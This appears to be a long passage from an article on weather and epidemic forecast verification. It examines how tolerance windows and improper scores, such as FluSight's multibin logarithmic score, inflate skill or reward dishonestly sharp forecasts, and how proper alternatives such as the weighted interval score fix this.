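Because the score rises as the window widens, evaluators need a threshold for useful skill. Roberts and Lean proposed (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of the map that was wet. If rain is rare, this is just over 0.5, and the score for a thin band of rain reaches it when the window is about twice as wide as the error in the band's position. They treat the smallest window that reaches the threshold as the finest scale at which the forecast is useful.

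The threshold's derivation is shaky. With one-cell windows, a forecast that assigns the fraction p to every cell scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.18 for p = 0.1. The threshold is meant to equal that score, but its value is 0.55. In *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, Antonio and Aitchison (2023) trace the difference to an inconsistency that Gregor Skok had noticed earlier. The derivation assumes the uniform forecast in the numerator but a random pattern of wet and dry cells in the denominator. Evaluators also apply the threshold to windows of every size, although the calculation is only for single cells.

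Antonio and Aitchison propose comparing the forecast with a random one that marks each cell as wet with probability p. For a window n cells wide, this random forecast scores about

2p² / (2p² + p(1 − p)/n² + s²)

where s² is the variance of the observed fractions. Suppose 10% of the map is wet and, for simplicity, that the real rain is also scattered at random, so that s² is p(1 − p)/n² as well. The conventional threshold is 0.55 throughout, while the random forecast scores:

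| Window width in cells | Score of the random forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.98 |

A forecast that contains no information about where it will rain passes as useful with a window only five cells wide. Real rain falls in clusters, which makes s² larger and slows the rise, but the random forecast still passes if the window is large enough. The JWGFVR guide gives the conventional threshold and equates useful skill with being "better than random", which is wrong for large windows.

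Antonio and Aitchison also found the problem in real forecasts of East African rain. For 15 March 2019, the forecast reached the conventional threshold at about 2,000 km, but at that scale the forecast and observed fractions were negatively correlated, so the model tended to put more rain where less fell. It beat the random forecast only at scales below about 200 km. For 31 May 2019, the forecast passed the threshold at about 1,500 km without beating the random one at any scale. The opposite error occurred for 1 March, when the forecast beat the random one at every scale but did not reach the threshold until about 100 km. Antonio and Aitchison picked these cases because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how often the threshold is misleading.

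The threshold's defenders can still make a narrower claim, which Antonio and Aitchison accept, that it is a good way to estimate how far the forecast rain is from the real rain. Skok and Roberts found in 2018 that displacements estimated this way correlated well with the actual ones. It is therefore reasonable to take "reaches the threshold at 60 km" to mean that the rain is typically about 30 km out of place, but reaching the threshold is poor evidence that the forecast beats chance.

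The score can also reward predicting too much rain. If a share p of the map is wet, a random forecaster who marks a share q of the cells as wet scores about 2pq/(p + q) with one-cell windows. When 10% of the map is wet, marking 10% scores 0.10 and marking everything scores 0.18, so a forecaster who knows nothing about where it will rain scores best by predicting rain everywhere. Antonio shows that over-prediction can raise the score with larger windows too. If the forecast and observed fractions are uncorrelated and both have standard deviations equal to the observed mean, Antonio's formula gives a score of 0.50 without over-prediction and 0.58 when the wet area is over-predicted by 73%. With a correlation of 0.5, the best over-prediction is 30%, which raises the score only from 0.75 to 0.77.

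The usual remedy, which Antonio recommends, is to mark the same share of cells as wet on both maps, such as the wettest 10%. This stops over-prediction from raising the score, but it also removes any penalty for getting the amount of rain wrong. Roberts and Lean's 12 km model predicted far too little heavy rain, and with a fixed threshold of 16 mm it scored only about 0.05 even for large windows. When the wettest cells on each map were compared instead, the score no longer showed that failure. Evaluators who use this method should report the bias in rainfall amounts separately.

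These weaknesses matter more when a computer optimises the score. Antonio and Aitchison cite several groups that have used the fractions skill score to evaluate machine-learned rain forecasts or to train models. A model trained on the score learns whatever distortions the score rewards. The fractions skill score usually rewards smoothing, as squared error does, but much less. Antonio found that when the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5, smoothing raises the fractions skill score by about 0.01 or less and the Brier divergence skill score by about 0.1. The Brier divergence skill score compares the same fractions but uses an independent reference, such as climatology. Its advantage is that over-predicting the wet area cannot improve it.

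Verifiers knew early on that people could abuse large windows. Ebert showed the Sydney forecasts at a 2007 workshop in Reading, England. At the same workshop, *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?* (Mason, 2007) presented satirical advice that Laurie Wilson had written in 2004 for anyone wanting a higher score. One tip was to claim that the model predicts averages over grid boxes, even if it doesn't, and then "make the boxes as large as possible." Another was to avoid observations, because they contain so much "noise", and check the model against its own shorter-range forecasts instead. The best option, according to Wilson, was to design a new score and ignore strict propriety, since "the values can be as high as desired".

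Wilson was mocking deliberate cheats, but an honest evaluator who makes the same choices gets the same inflated score. Roberts and Lean's best defence is that they published the whole curve of scores against window size, so readers could see how much of a high score came from the window.

### Airfield forecasts

Günter Mahringer and Horst Frey of Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service, presented a different kind of tolerance at the Reading workshop. Their *TAF and TREND Verification* deals with terminal aerodrome forecasts, which airlines use to plan flights. These forecasts often give more than one value for the same hour, such as a visibility of 4,000 m with temporary drops to 700 m, so it is unclear which value an evaluator should score. Mahringer (2012) wrote in *The Role of Meteorological Forecast Verification in Aviation* that forecasters had not accepted the older verification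 methods.

The Austrian method uses all the observations within an hour. It compares the best forecast conditions with the best observed ones, and the worst with the worst, using classes such as 600 to 800 m of visibility. Jurković, Pasarić and Kos write in *Displaying the Verification Results of Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts for Thunderstorms and Visibility* that a version Mahringer published in 2008 became one of the leading approaches.

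Checking both ends of the forecast range largely prevents forecasters from scoring well by widening it until it covers everything. In an example from Mahringer, the forecast for 8 to 9 o'clock was 4,000 m with temporary drops to 700 m, and the two readings were 3,000 and 6,000 m. A simple tolerance would accept the 3,000 m reading because it lies inside the forecast range. The Austrian method compares the forecast low of 700 m with the observed low of 3,000 m and records the forecast as far too pessimistic. It also counts fog that arrives an hour later than forecast as an error in both hours.

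The rule for wind direction is looser. A direction counts as correct if it lies within 30° of any forecast direction, and every forecast counts as correct when the wind is below 7 knots. One named direction therefore covers a sixth of the compass. If winds blew equally often from all directions and were light half the time, a forecaster who always said "north" would be scored correct 58% of the time. Always naming both north and south would raise that to 67%. A 2009 poster by the MET Alliance, a group of European aviation weather services that adopted the method, gives 20° as an example tolerance.

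Mahringer and Frey did not score the same forecasts with an older method, so it is hard to tell how much the design changed measured performance. The closest evidence is Mahringer's later comparison of scores with and without the "possible, temporary" conditions in the forecasts. Including them widened the range. This raised the scores for rain, snow and thunderstorms, because many of the hits were in those conditions, but not for wind.

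Wide ranges also produced many false alarms. In Mahringer and Frey's results for Linz, the forecasts included moderate or heavy rain in 390 of 4,537 hours, and it fell in 62. They correctly included it in 45 of those 62 hours, but 88% of the warnings were false. Overall, the forecasts were right in 92.0% of the hours, while a forecaster who never predicted such rain would have been right in 98.6%.

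The defence is that a missed hazard costs an airline much more than a false alarm. The JWGFVR guide says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event can be justified in such cases, and gives fog at airports as an example. Mahringer's comparison of human and automated forecasts at one airport supports this. The human forecasts caught 16 of the 18 hours with visibility below 150 m, but wrongly predicted it in 54 others. The automated forecasts caught 2 of the 18 and wrongly predicted it in 4 others. Yet the automated forecasts had the right visibility class 93.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the human ones, so they score better on percent correct despite missing most of the dense fog. The MET Alliance concluded that percent correct and the official aviation hit rate "do not tell anything about forecast quality".

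The range method still loses information. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of fog, the method treats fog as inside the forecast range and cannot check whether 30% was the right probability. Sharpe (2017), in *The final approach?*, proposed matching observations to the official definition of each forecast term and using reliability tables, which compare stated probabilities with how often the events happened. This removes the need for a range and tests the probabilities forecasters gave.

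### Ignoring errors within the measurement range

Rain maps and airfield forecasts have reasons for tolerance besides bad measurements. Harmel and Smith (2007) addressed observation error directly in *Consideration of measurement uncertainty in the evaluation of goodness-of-fit*. Because measurements of river flow and pollution can be very uncertain, Harmel and Smith proposed setting the error to zero whenever a model's prediction falls within the measurement's uncertainty range. If the prediction falls outside, the error is its distance from the nearest edge of the range.

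Hydrologists often put such errors into the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is a squared-error skill score with the average measurement as its reference forecast. Suppose the recorded flows are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so that the average is 5 and the reference's squared errors add up to 20. A good model predicts 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5. A constant forecast predicts 5 every time. If evaluators reduce the forecast's errors but leave the reference's errors alone, the skill scores are:

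| Uncertainty range | Good model | Constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| ±1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ±2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The good model has little left to gain, so the constant forecast gets most of the benefit. As with mismatched windows, the constant forecast's skill returns to zero if evaluators also reduce the reference forecast's errors.

In practice, the effect seems to have been smaller. Slides from the US Agricultural Research Service, where Harmel worked, report a "modest improvement" for both good and poor predictions when the data were very uncertain. They also warn that measurement uncertainty shouldn't make poor performance look satisfactory, especially when the model has large structural errors. The gains were probably modest because river flows usually vary far more than their measurement errors, whereas the ±2 range in the example is nearly as large as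 the standard deviation of the flows. When the range is that wide, hydrologists can check for inflation by scoring the long-run average in the same way as the model.

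## The influenza forecasting contest and its tolerance window

Tolerance windows can distort probability forecasts as well as single-number ones. The best-documented case is FluSight, a contest in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has invited research teams since 2013/14 to forecast each influenza season as it unfolds. For four seasons, CDC gave forecasters credit for probability placed both on and near the recorded value. A statistician then showed that a team could have raised its scores by distorting its forecasts, and CDC dropped the rule.

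### What the teams forecast

In those years, teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. Each week, they forecast seven quantities for the country and for each of ten regions: the percentages for the next four weeks of data, the season's highest weekly percentage, the week of that peak, and the week of onset, which is the first of at least three consecutive weeks above a regional baseline. They assigned a probability to every possible outcome, with the percentages divided into narrow bins.

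CDC publishes a first figure for each week within days and revises it as late reports arrive. CDC scored the forecasts against the figures published in week 28, in July. The organisers had chosen that date in advance to represent the final values, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019).

The first contest had only a qualitative evaluation. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* records that CDC introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season. The modified version, the *multibin logarithmic score*, adds up the probabilities of the recorded outcome y and its d neighbours on each side before taking the logarithm:

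log(p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y₎ + … + p₍y+d₎)

FluSight leaves out the minus sign used earlier for the logarithmic score, so higher is better and the maximum is 0. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an early version of the rules, a team assigns probability 0.2 to onset in week 44, 0.3 to week 45 and 0.1 to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores log(0.6), or −0.51. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, it would get log(0.3), or −1.20. A forecast that assigns zero probability to the whole window scores −10 instead of minus infinity.

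The window for onset and peak week was always one week either side. For percentages, it was one bin either side in 2015/16, when bins were half a percentage point wide. From the next season, bins were 0.1 points wide and the window was five bins either side, or roughly ±0.5 points.

### The organisers' reasons

CDC designed the score in consultation with the teams. They chose the window to represent an error too small to significantly affect policymakers' decisions, according to *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018). A health department that would do the same thing at 3.1% as at 3.4% has little reason to care which value a team favoured.

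The score is also easy to interpret. Reich, Brooks and colleagues used it to compare 22 models over seven seasons in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (2019). They averaged the scores and reversed the logarithm, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model placed inside the window. In New England (region 1), the better models averaged 0.54 for the four weekly percentages. A health official can read this as a typical probability of 54% for the range counted as accurate.

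That number is hard to interpret without a reference forecast. One of the 22 models gave every bin the same probability, and it scored 0.08 for the weekly percentages in every region. The window alone explains this score, since it covered 11 of the 131 bins, or 8.4%. Without the window, the model would have scored 1/131, or 0.8%, so the tolerance raised the score of a forecast with no information elevenfold. A model that repeated the historical pattern and ignored the current season scored 0.37 in region 1 but only 0.12 in region 6, where the better models averaged 0.24. The better models therefore doubled the historical score in region 6 but raised it by less than half in region 1, even though their scores were much higher in region 1. Reich and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by publishing the historical model's scores and using the same window for every model.

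Data revisions gave the organisers another reason for tolerance. Across all regions, 10% of the first figures differed from the final ones by more than 0.5 points. That share was over half in region 9 and less than 1% in region 5. If a revision moves the recorded value by 0.1 points, the window loses one bin at one end and gains one at the other, so the score of a smooth forecast hardly changes.

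This is an advantage for anyone who scores forecasts before the data are final. But much of the harm from revisions occurred before scoring, because teams had to base their forecasts on the early figures, and a window around the final figure doesn't correct errors in that input. Reich and colleagues found that when the first figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the forecast scores of four leading models were 0.29 lower on average.

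Reich and colleagues acknowledged that the multibin score was not proper. They noted a suggestion in the literature that the difference may be negligible in practice when an improper score is derived from a proper one and the sample is large enough.

### Why the best report is too sharp

Johannes Bracher, a statistician at the University of Zurich, objected in a letter to the same journal, *PNAS*, later in 2019. The letter had little room for detail, so *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) gives the full argument.

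Take a forecast and replace each probability with the average of itself and its d neighbours on either side. Bracher calls this a blurred version of the forecast. Its probability for outcome t is

b₍t₎ = (p₍t−d₎ + … + p₍t+d₎) / (2d + 1)

The sum in brackets is the one inside the multibin score. The score is therefore

log[(2d + 1) · b₍y₎] = log b₍y₎ + log(2d + 1)

(The algebra assumes that the d outermost bins at each end have zero probability. Adding empty bins can always ensure this.) The last term is the same for every forecast, so the multibin score differs from the ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred forecast only by a constant.

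The ordinary logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the expected score is highest when the blurred forecast matches the forecaster's belief. If forecasters submit their belief, the blurring makes it too wide. They can expect a higher score by submitting a narrower forecast, which the blurring widens to match their belief.

Averaging over 2d + 1 neighbouring bins adds d(d + 1)/3 to the variance of a forecast, measured in squared bins. If some report matches the forecaster's belief exactly after this blurring, it is the best report, and its variance is smaller than the belief's by that amount. Suppose a forecaster gives weeks 2 to 6 probabilities of 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12 of being the peak. The variance is 7/6, and with d = 1 the blurring adds 2/3, so the best report has a variance of 1/2. It gives weeks 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and rules out weeks 2 and 6, which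 the forecaster considers possible. The expected score is −0.375, compared with −0.447 for reporting the belief itself.

Bracher's simplest example is starker. A forecaster is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks each equally likely. The scores are:

| Actual peak | Honest report (1/3 each) | "Certainly week 4" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 3 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | 0 |
| Week 4 | log(1) = 0 | 0 |
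| Week 5 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | 0 |
| Expected score | −0.270 | 0 |

Falsely claiming certainty about week 4 scores at least as well as the honest report in every case the forecaster considers possible, and better in two of the three. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the honest report would get −1.10 in all three cases, while the false claim would get −10, the floor CDC set, two times in three.

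The trick works because the window moves with the outcome. Probability placed on week 4 counts in full if the peak comes in week 3, 4 or 5, but probability placed on week 3 doesn't count if the peak comes in week 5. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that a percentage will be between 2.0% and 3.0%, but has no idea where in that range, gets a perfect score by claiming to be certain of 2.5%. With fixed bins that don't overlap, however wide, each bit of probability can count for only one bin, and the logarithmic score stays proper.

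Sometimes the best report has a different shape from the belief. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely peak, and the best report says that it cannot be week 4:

| Week | Belief | Best report | Score if honest | Score with best report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |
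| 5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.69 |

The altered forecast's two separated peaks cover all five weeks. If the season peaks in week 4, both halves of the probability fall inside the window, so the forecast gets a perfect score. Its expected score is −0.462, compared with −0.637 for the honest forecast. This time there is some risk, because the altered forecast scores worse than the honest one if the season peaks in week 3 or 5.

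The week reported as most likely can also differ from the one the forecaster believes is most likely. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak will fall in week 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5% and 2.5%. The report with the highest expected score puts about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5. Someone who reads that forecast will plan for a peak in week 3, which the forecaster believes has only a 20% chance.

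In these examples, a large sample does not make impropriety harmless. The dishonest forecaster has an advantage in the expected score of each forecast, so averaging over more forecasts doesn't shrink the advantage and only makes it more certain that this forecaster comes out ahead. A large sample can make impropriety harmless when a skill score's reference comes from the same data, as with the Brier skill score described earlier.

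### The test on real forecasts

Bracher then tried the method on forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose model had done remarkably well for several years. He took the team's national forecasts for 2016/17, treated each one as an honest belief, and computed the report with the best expected multibin score. The computation used only the submitted forecast and never the outcome, so the altered versions contained no new information. All seven average scores improved:

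| Target | Original score | Altered score | Typical probability inside the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 74% → 83% |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 44% → 47% |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 43% → 46% |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 41% → 43% |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 | 68% → 72% |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 62% → 65% |
| Highest percentage | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% → 55% |

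The last column applies Reich and colleagues' conversion to the scores. The altered one-week-ahead forecasts scored better than the originals on the contest's measure, even though they were rows of spikes with gaps between them and Bracher thought them unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

The result comes from one team in one season, and the forecasts from successive weeks overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain also depends on the original forecasts being reasonably good, because a team that was already overconfident could score worse by sharpening its forecasts further. But the derivation predicts an improvement for a well-calibrated team, and the improvement appeared for every target.

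The gain was also large enough to affect comparisons between models. Reich and colleagues found that the three best statistical models outscored the three best models based on disease transmission by 0.49 to 0.43 for one-week-ahead forecasts. Altering the Los Alamos forecasts raised the equivalent number by 0.09. The comparison is rough because the seasons and regions differ, but a gap of a few hundredths between two models could come from how sharply their forecasts are stated.

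### Gaming without intent

Bracher wrote that he strongly doubted that participants had consciously tried to game the contest, but he was concerned that it could happen by accident. Forecasters commonly tune their models by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to some seasons, scoring it on the others and keeping the settings that score best. If they use the multibin score for this, they will tend to keep settings that make the forecasts too narrow.

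Suppose a model's forecasts are bell curves, centred correctly on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the curves also have the correct standard deviation of 0.5, the expected multibin score for a ±0.5 window is about −0.745. Narrowing them to 0.4 raises the score slightly, to about −0.726, but going much narrower lowers it again. A program that tunes the width would therefore choose about 0.4, and the modeller would see only that this setting had worked best on past seasons. With the ordinary logarithmic score, the program would choose 0.5.

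No one has shown that this happened in FluSight, and at least one leading team took a precaution against it. Brooks and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, combined several forecasting methods and chose the weights with the ordinary logarithmic score, which they noted was proper. CDC ranked their system the most accurate of the 14 entries in 2015/16 by the multibin score. So a team could win without tuning its weights to the contest's rule, but we can't infer from this how much the other teams gained or lost.

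### The reply and the change of rules

Reich and seven colleagues replied in *PNAS*. Two of them worked at CDC, and another, Dave Osthus, was on the Los Alamos team whose forecasts Bracher had altered. Their reply, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, discussed how useful different scores are in public health.

The tolerance window had some justification. An ordinary logarithmic score with bins of 0.1 points gives a forecast no credit for putting its probability on 3.1% when the recorded value is 3.2%. It also represents good forecasts as tiny probabilities, which are hard to explain to a health official. If all the teams submit smooth, honest forecasts, the multibin score measures something officials want to know.

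But a contest score also gives teams an incentive to submit whatever scores best, and once they do, the advantages start to disappear. The number is no longer the probability that the forecaster really gives to the window, and a very sharp report is not robust to revisions. In the three-week example, if a revision moves the recorded peak from week 5 to week 6, the honest report's score drops from −0.41 to −1.10, while the score for "certainly week 4" drops from 0 to −10.

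Bracher proposed evaluating forecasts with a proper score, such as the ordinary logarithmic score, and reporting more readable measures alongside it. This keeps most of what the organisers wanted, because officials can still see how much probability fell within half a point of the outcome, as long as teams have no reason to maximise that number.

CDC adopted the ordinary, single-bin logarithmic score from the 2019/20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (2021) attributes the change to Bracher's work and the response to it. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (2022), CDC kept the floor of −10. The floor also makes the score improper, because a forecaster loses nothing by cutting a probability of 0.00004 to zero and moving it to other outcomes. The possible gain is usually tiny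 compared with the gains from a window.

The two sides then worked together. Bracher and Reich, with two other researchers, wrote *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021), which explains the *weighted interval score*. FluSight has used this score since it returned in 2021/22 with a new target, the number of people admitted to hospital with confirmed influenza. Instead of a probability for every bin, teams submit a median and a set of ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. If a range from l to u should miss with probability α, its penalty is

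(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the recorded value to the range, if it lies outside)

The weighted interval score is a weighted average of these penalties and the absolute error of the median. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range of 100 to 200 admissions, α is 0.2. The penalty is 100 if the recorded value falls inside the range, 110 if it is 201, and 600 if it is 250.

So a near miss gets a much smaller penalty than a bad one, which is what the organisers had wanted from the window. But forecasters can't gain by making the range too narrow. Lowering the upper end by one admission always takes 1 off the penalty, but adds 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the range. These two effects balance when the chance of landing above the range is α/2, or 10% in this example. The same holds at the lower end, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest range.

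The weighted interval score is harder to interpret than a probability, so CDC divides it by the score of a baseline forecast. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline carried forward the current number of admissions, and a result below 1 meant that a model had beaten it. Beating the baseline is difficult in some seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models did so in 2021–22.

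The changes in score and target make long-term progress hard to measure. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons, but uses a logarithmic score for those up to 2019/20 and a relative weighted interval score for those from 2021/22 to 2024/25. It was still possible to compare types of model within seasons, and ensembles, which combine several forecasts, did better overall.

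### An older weather score without the logarithm

Meteorologists had used a similar window two decades earlier. In *A Strategy for Verification of Weather Element Forecasts*, Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger (1999) proposed new scores for ensembles, including the probability the forecast gives to a window of ±c around the observation. Seminar slides from the Canadian Meteorological Centre (2004) list windows of ±1 °C for temperature and ±1 m/s for wind. For rain, the window ran from the observed amount divided by √2 to that amount multiplied by √2. According to the slides, the score has the advantages of being simple and easy to read as a probability, and it rewards narrow forecasts correctly centred on the observation.

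Forecasters don't know the observation in advance, though, so what matters is the score they can expect. Let h(x) be the probability, according to the forecaster's belief, that the observation falls within c of x. If the forecaster reports a distribution with density r(x), the expected score is

∫ r(x) h(x) dx

This is a weighted average of h(x), with weights that the forecaster chooses. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the forecaster does best by putting all the weight where h(x) is largest. That is the midpoint of the modal interval, which also wins the most hits when forecasters report a single number. The score therefore gives forecasters a reason to leave out the uncertainty that an ensemble is meant to measure.

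Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the window is ±1 °C. The expected scores are:

| Standard deviation reported | Expected probability score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 °C (honest) | 27.6% |
| 1 °C | 34.5% |
| 0 °C (certain of 20 °C) | 38.3% |

FluSight's logarithm limits this behaviour. With the same belief and window, the best bell curve under the logarithmic version has a standard deviation of about 1.9 °C, because the logarithm heavily penalises a forecast that gives the window almost no probability. Complete certainty is the best forecast under the multibin score only if the window covers everything the forecaster thinks possible, whereas without the logarithm it is best however narrow the window is.

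Brehmer and Gneiting show that this also makes the older score hard to repair. Many improper scores become proper if the evaluator replaces each submitted forecast with the optimal report for it and scores that instead. But if forecasts must have a probability density, a spike at one exact value isn't allowed, and the forecaster can always do slightly better by making the peak narrower. No optimal report exists in that case.

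## Treating the observation as a probability distribution

A tolerance window has sharp cutoffs, but small measurement errors are usually more common than large ones. If evaluators know roughly how large the errors are, they can replace the recorded value with a probability distribution and score the forecast against that distribution. Candille and Talagrand (2008) proposed this in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems* and called it the *observational-probability method*.

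Treating the observation as a distribution is appealing because an ensemble forecast is also a distribution, so the method represents both in the same way. It also requires few new tools, because most standard scores for probability forecasts still work when the observation is a probability rather than a definite yes or no, as Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) point out in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*.

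### From a yes or no to a probability

Suppose a thermometer reads −0.3 °C, its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the forecast gave a probability of frost (a temperature below 0 °C). Ordinarily, the evaluator would record that frost occurred and put a 1 into the Brier score. Under the observational-probability method, the evaluator centres the error distribution on the reading, which gives a bell curve around −0.3 °C. The share of that curve below zero is Φ(0.6), or 0.73. Calling this probability q, the evaluator then uses it in place of the 1:

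(p − q)²

| Forecast chance of frost | Brier score, ignoring the error | Brier score with q = 0.73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.075 |

A forecast of 70% now scores almost perfectly, and a forecast made with certainty receives a penalty. If the reading were −2 °C, q would be above 0.9999 and the scores would hardly change, so the method matters most for readings near the threshold.

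Evaluators can do the same for every possible threshold and add up the results. This gives a continuous ranked probability score with a smooth curve in place of the step at the recorded value. The rank histogram is the only common tool that Candille and Talagrand could not adapt. It shows how often the observation falls between each pair of neighbouring ensemble members, so it needs a single observed number.

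### What happens to reliability and resolution

Meteorologists look for two qualities in probability forecasts. *Reliability* means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that frost follows 30% of the forecasts that give it a 30% chance. *Resolution* means that the observed frequencies differ between forecasts, as when frost is much more common after a forecast of 80% than after one of 20%. Forecasts that always state the long-run frequency are perfectly reliable but have no resolution. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical adjustment can in principle always fix poor reliability, but it cannot add resolution.

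The average Brier score contains both. Group the forecasts by their stated probability p, and let q̄ₚ be the average of q within a group and q̄ the average over all cases. The score is then

average of (p − q̄ₚ)² − average of (q̄ₚ − q̄)² + variance of q

The terms are the penalty for poor reliability, the reward for resolution, and the *uncertainty*, which is the score of a constant forecast of q̄. The decomposition holds whether q is always 0 or 1 or can take values in between.

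Another measure, the *relative operating characteristic* (ROC), tests how well forecasts separate events from non-events. Evaluators count a forecast as a warning if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, then plot the share of events that had a warning against the share of non-events that had one. They repeat this for every threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

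In Candille and Talagrand's simulations, the observational-probability method improved resolution compared with ignoring observation error, but worsened reliability and the ROC score. They found the same pattern in the Canadian Meteorological Centre's operational ensemble. The worse ROC score makes sense because the frost reading above now counts as 0.73 of an event and 0.27 of a non-event, so a frost warning for it also counts as 0.27 of a false alarm.

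Santos and Ghelli (2011) applied the method to rain in *Observational probability method to assess ensemble precipitation forecasts*, using one ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and one from the Spanish weather service. They were concerned with a mismatch of scale rather than faulty gauges, since a model gives one rainfall amount for a whole grid box while gauges inside the box record different amounts. They took the spread of those amounts as the distribution of the observation. Resolution improved and reliability became much worse, especially for low rainfall thresholds. The overall Brier skill score rose, except at low thresholds.

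### Better forecasts or a different target?

Both methods scored the same forecasts, so the higher resolution, which Santos and Ghelli read as better skill, can't mean that the forecasts improved. The remaining possibility is that the new score measures their skill more accurately.

A simple case, in which the true skill is known, shows that this need not be so. Suppose the true temperature varies around its average with a variance of 1. A forecaster can anticipate most of this, leaving errors with a variance of 0.25, and gives an honest probability that the true temperature will be above average. The thermometer's error also has a variance of 0.25. If all the distributions are normal, the long-run results are:

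| | Scored against the true value | Scored against the record, ignoring the error | Observational-probability method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant forecast of 50% (uncertainty) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.1568 |
| Reliability penalty | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.0085 |
| Resolution | 0.1350 | 0.1024 | 0.0833 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.1150 | 0.1509 | 0.0820 |
| Lead over the constant forecast | 0.1350 | 0.0991 | 0.0748 |
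| Skill | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The method raises the forecaster's skill from 0.40 to 0.48, even though its lead over the constant forecast shrinks from 0.099 to 0.075. Skill rises because the constant forecast's penalty, the denominator of the skill score, falls by more than a third. A wide tolerance window raises skill in the same way.

The example also reproduces the published pattern. The reliability penalty more than doubles, although the forecaster's probabilities are perfectly reliable for the true temperature. Resolution falls, but the Brier skill score uses resolution divided by uncertainty, and that ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.53.

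The constant forecast's score improves from 0.250 to 0.157 without any change in the forecast. If evaluators score the reference forecast in the same way, the constant forecast still has zero skill. If they instead compare 0.157 with an older published score of 0.250, the constant forecast appears to have a skill of 0.37.

Evaluators can also average the ordinary Brier score over the two possible truths, weighting each by its probability:

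q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so both versions rank forecasters identically. In the example, it averages 0.093, and including it brings the constant forecast back to 0.250 and the forecaster to 0.175. This lowers the skill from 0.48 to 0.30. The forecasts, records and assumed error are the same in both versions, so readers need to know which version produced a figure before they can take it as the forecaster's skill.

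The first version can also overestimate skill. With an error variance of 0.05, the true skill is still 0.54, but the observational-probability method gives 0.59, while ignoring the error gives 0.51. Candille and Talagrand similarly found that, below a certain size of error, the method made resolution look better than it would have if they had measured the "real" performance, without any observation error.

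Talagrand and colleagues also acknowledged that the method still tests how well the forecast fits the observation, and that the measured performance can fall once the forecast error becomes smaller than the observation error. In the example, cutting the variance of the forecaster's errors from 0.25 to 0.09 improves the Brier score from 0.082 to 0.072. Cutting it further to 0.01 worsens the score to 0.085, because the forecaster becomes more certain than the distribution around the reading allows.

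The method is easier to defend for differences between gauges than for instrument error. If 30% of the gauges in a grid box record more than 5 mm, then 0.3 is the actual share of gauge sites with that much rain, and a forecaster who says 30% for a random site in the box deserves a good score. But if the forecast is for the average over the box, the method can penalize a correct forecast. Suppose ten gauges record 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm. A forecaster who correctly expects an average of 2 mm gives a 100% chance of more than 1 mm, but only 40% of the gauges exceed 1 mm, so the penalty is 0.36. For more than 5 mm, the forecaster gives a 0% chance and 20% of the gauges exceed that amount, so the penalty is 0.04. This may be why Santos and Ghelli found the worst reliability at low thresholds and in boxes where the rainfall was most skewed.

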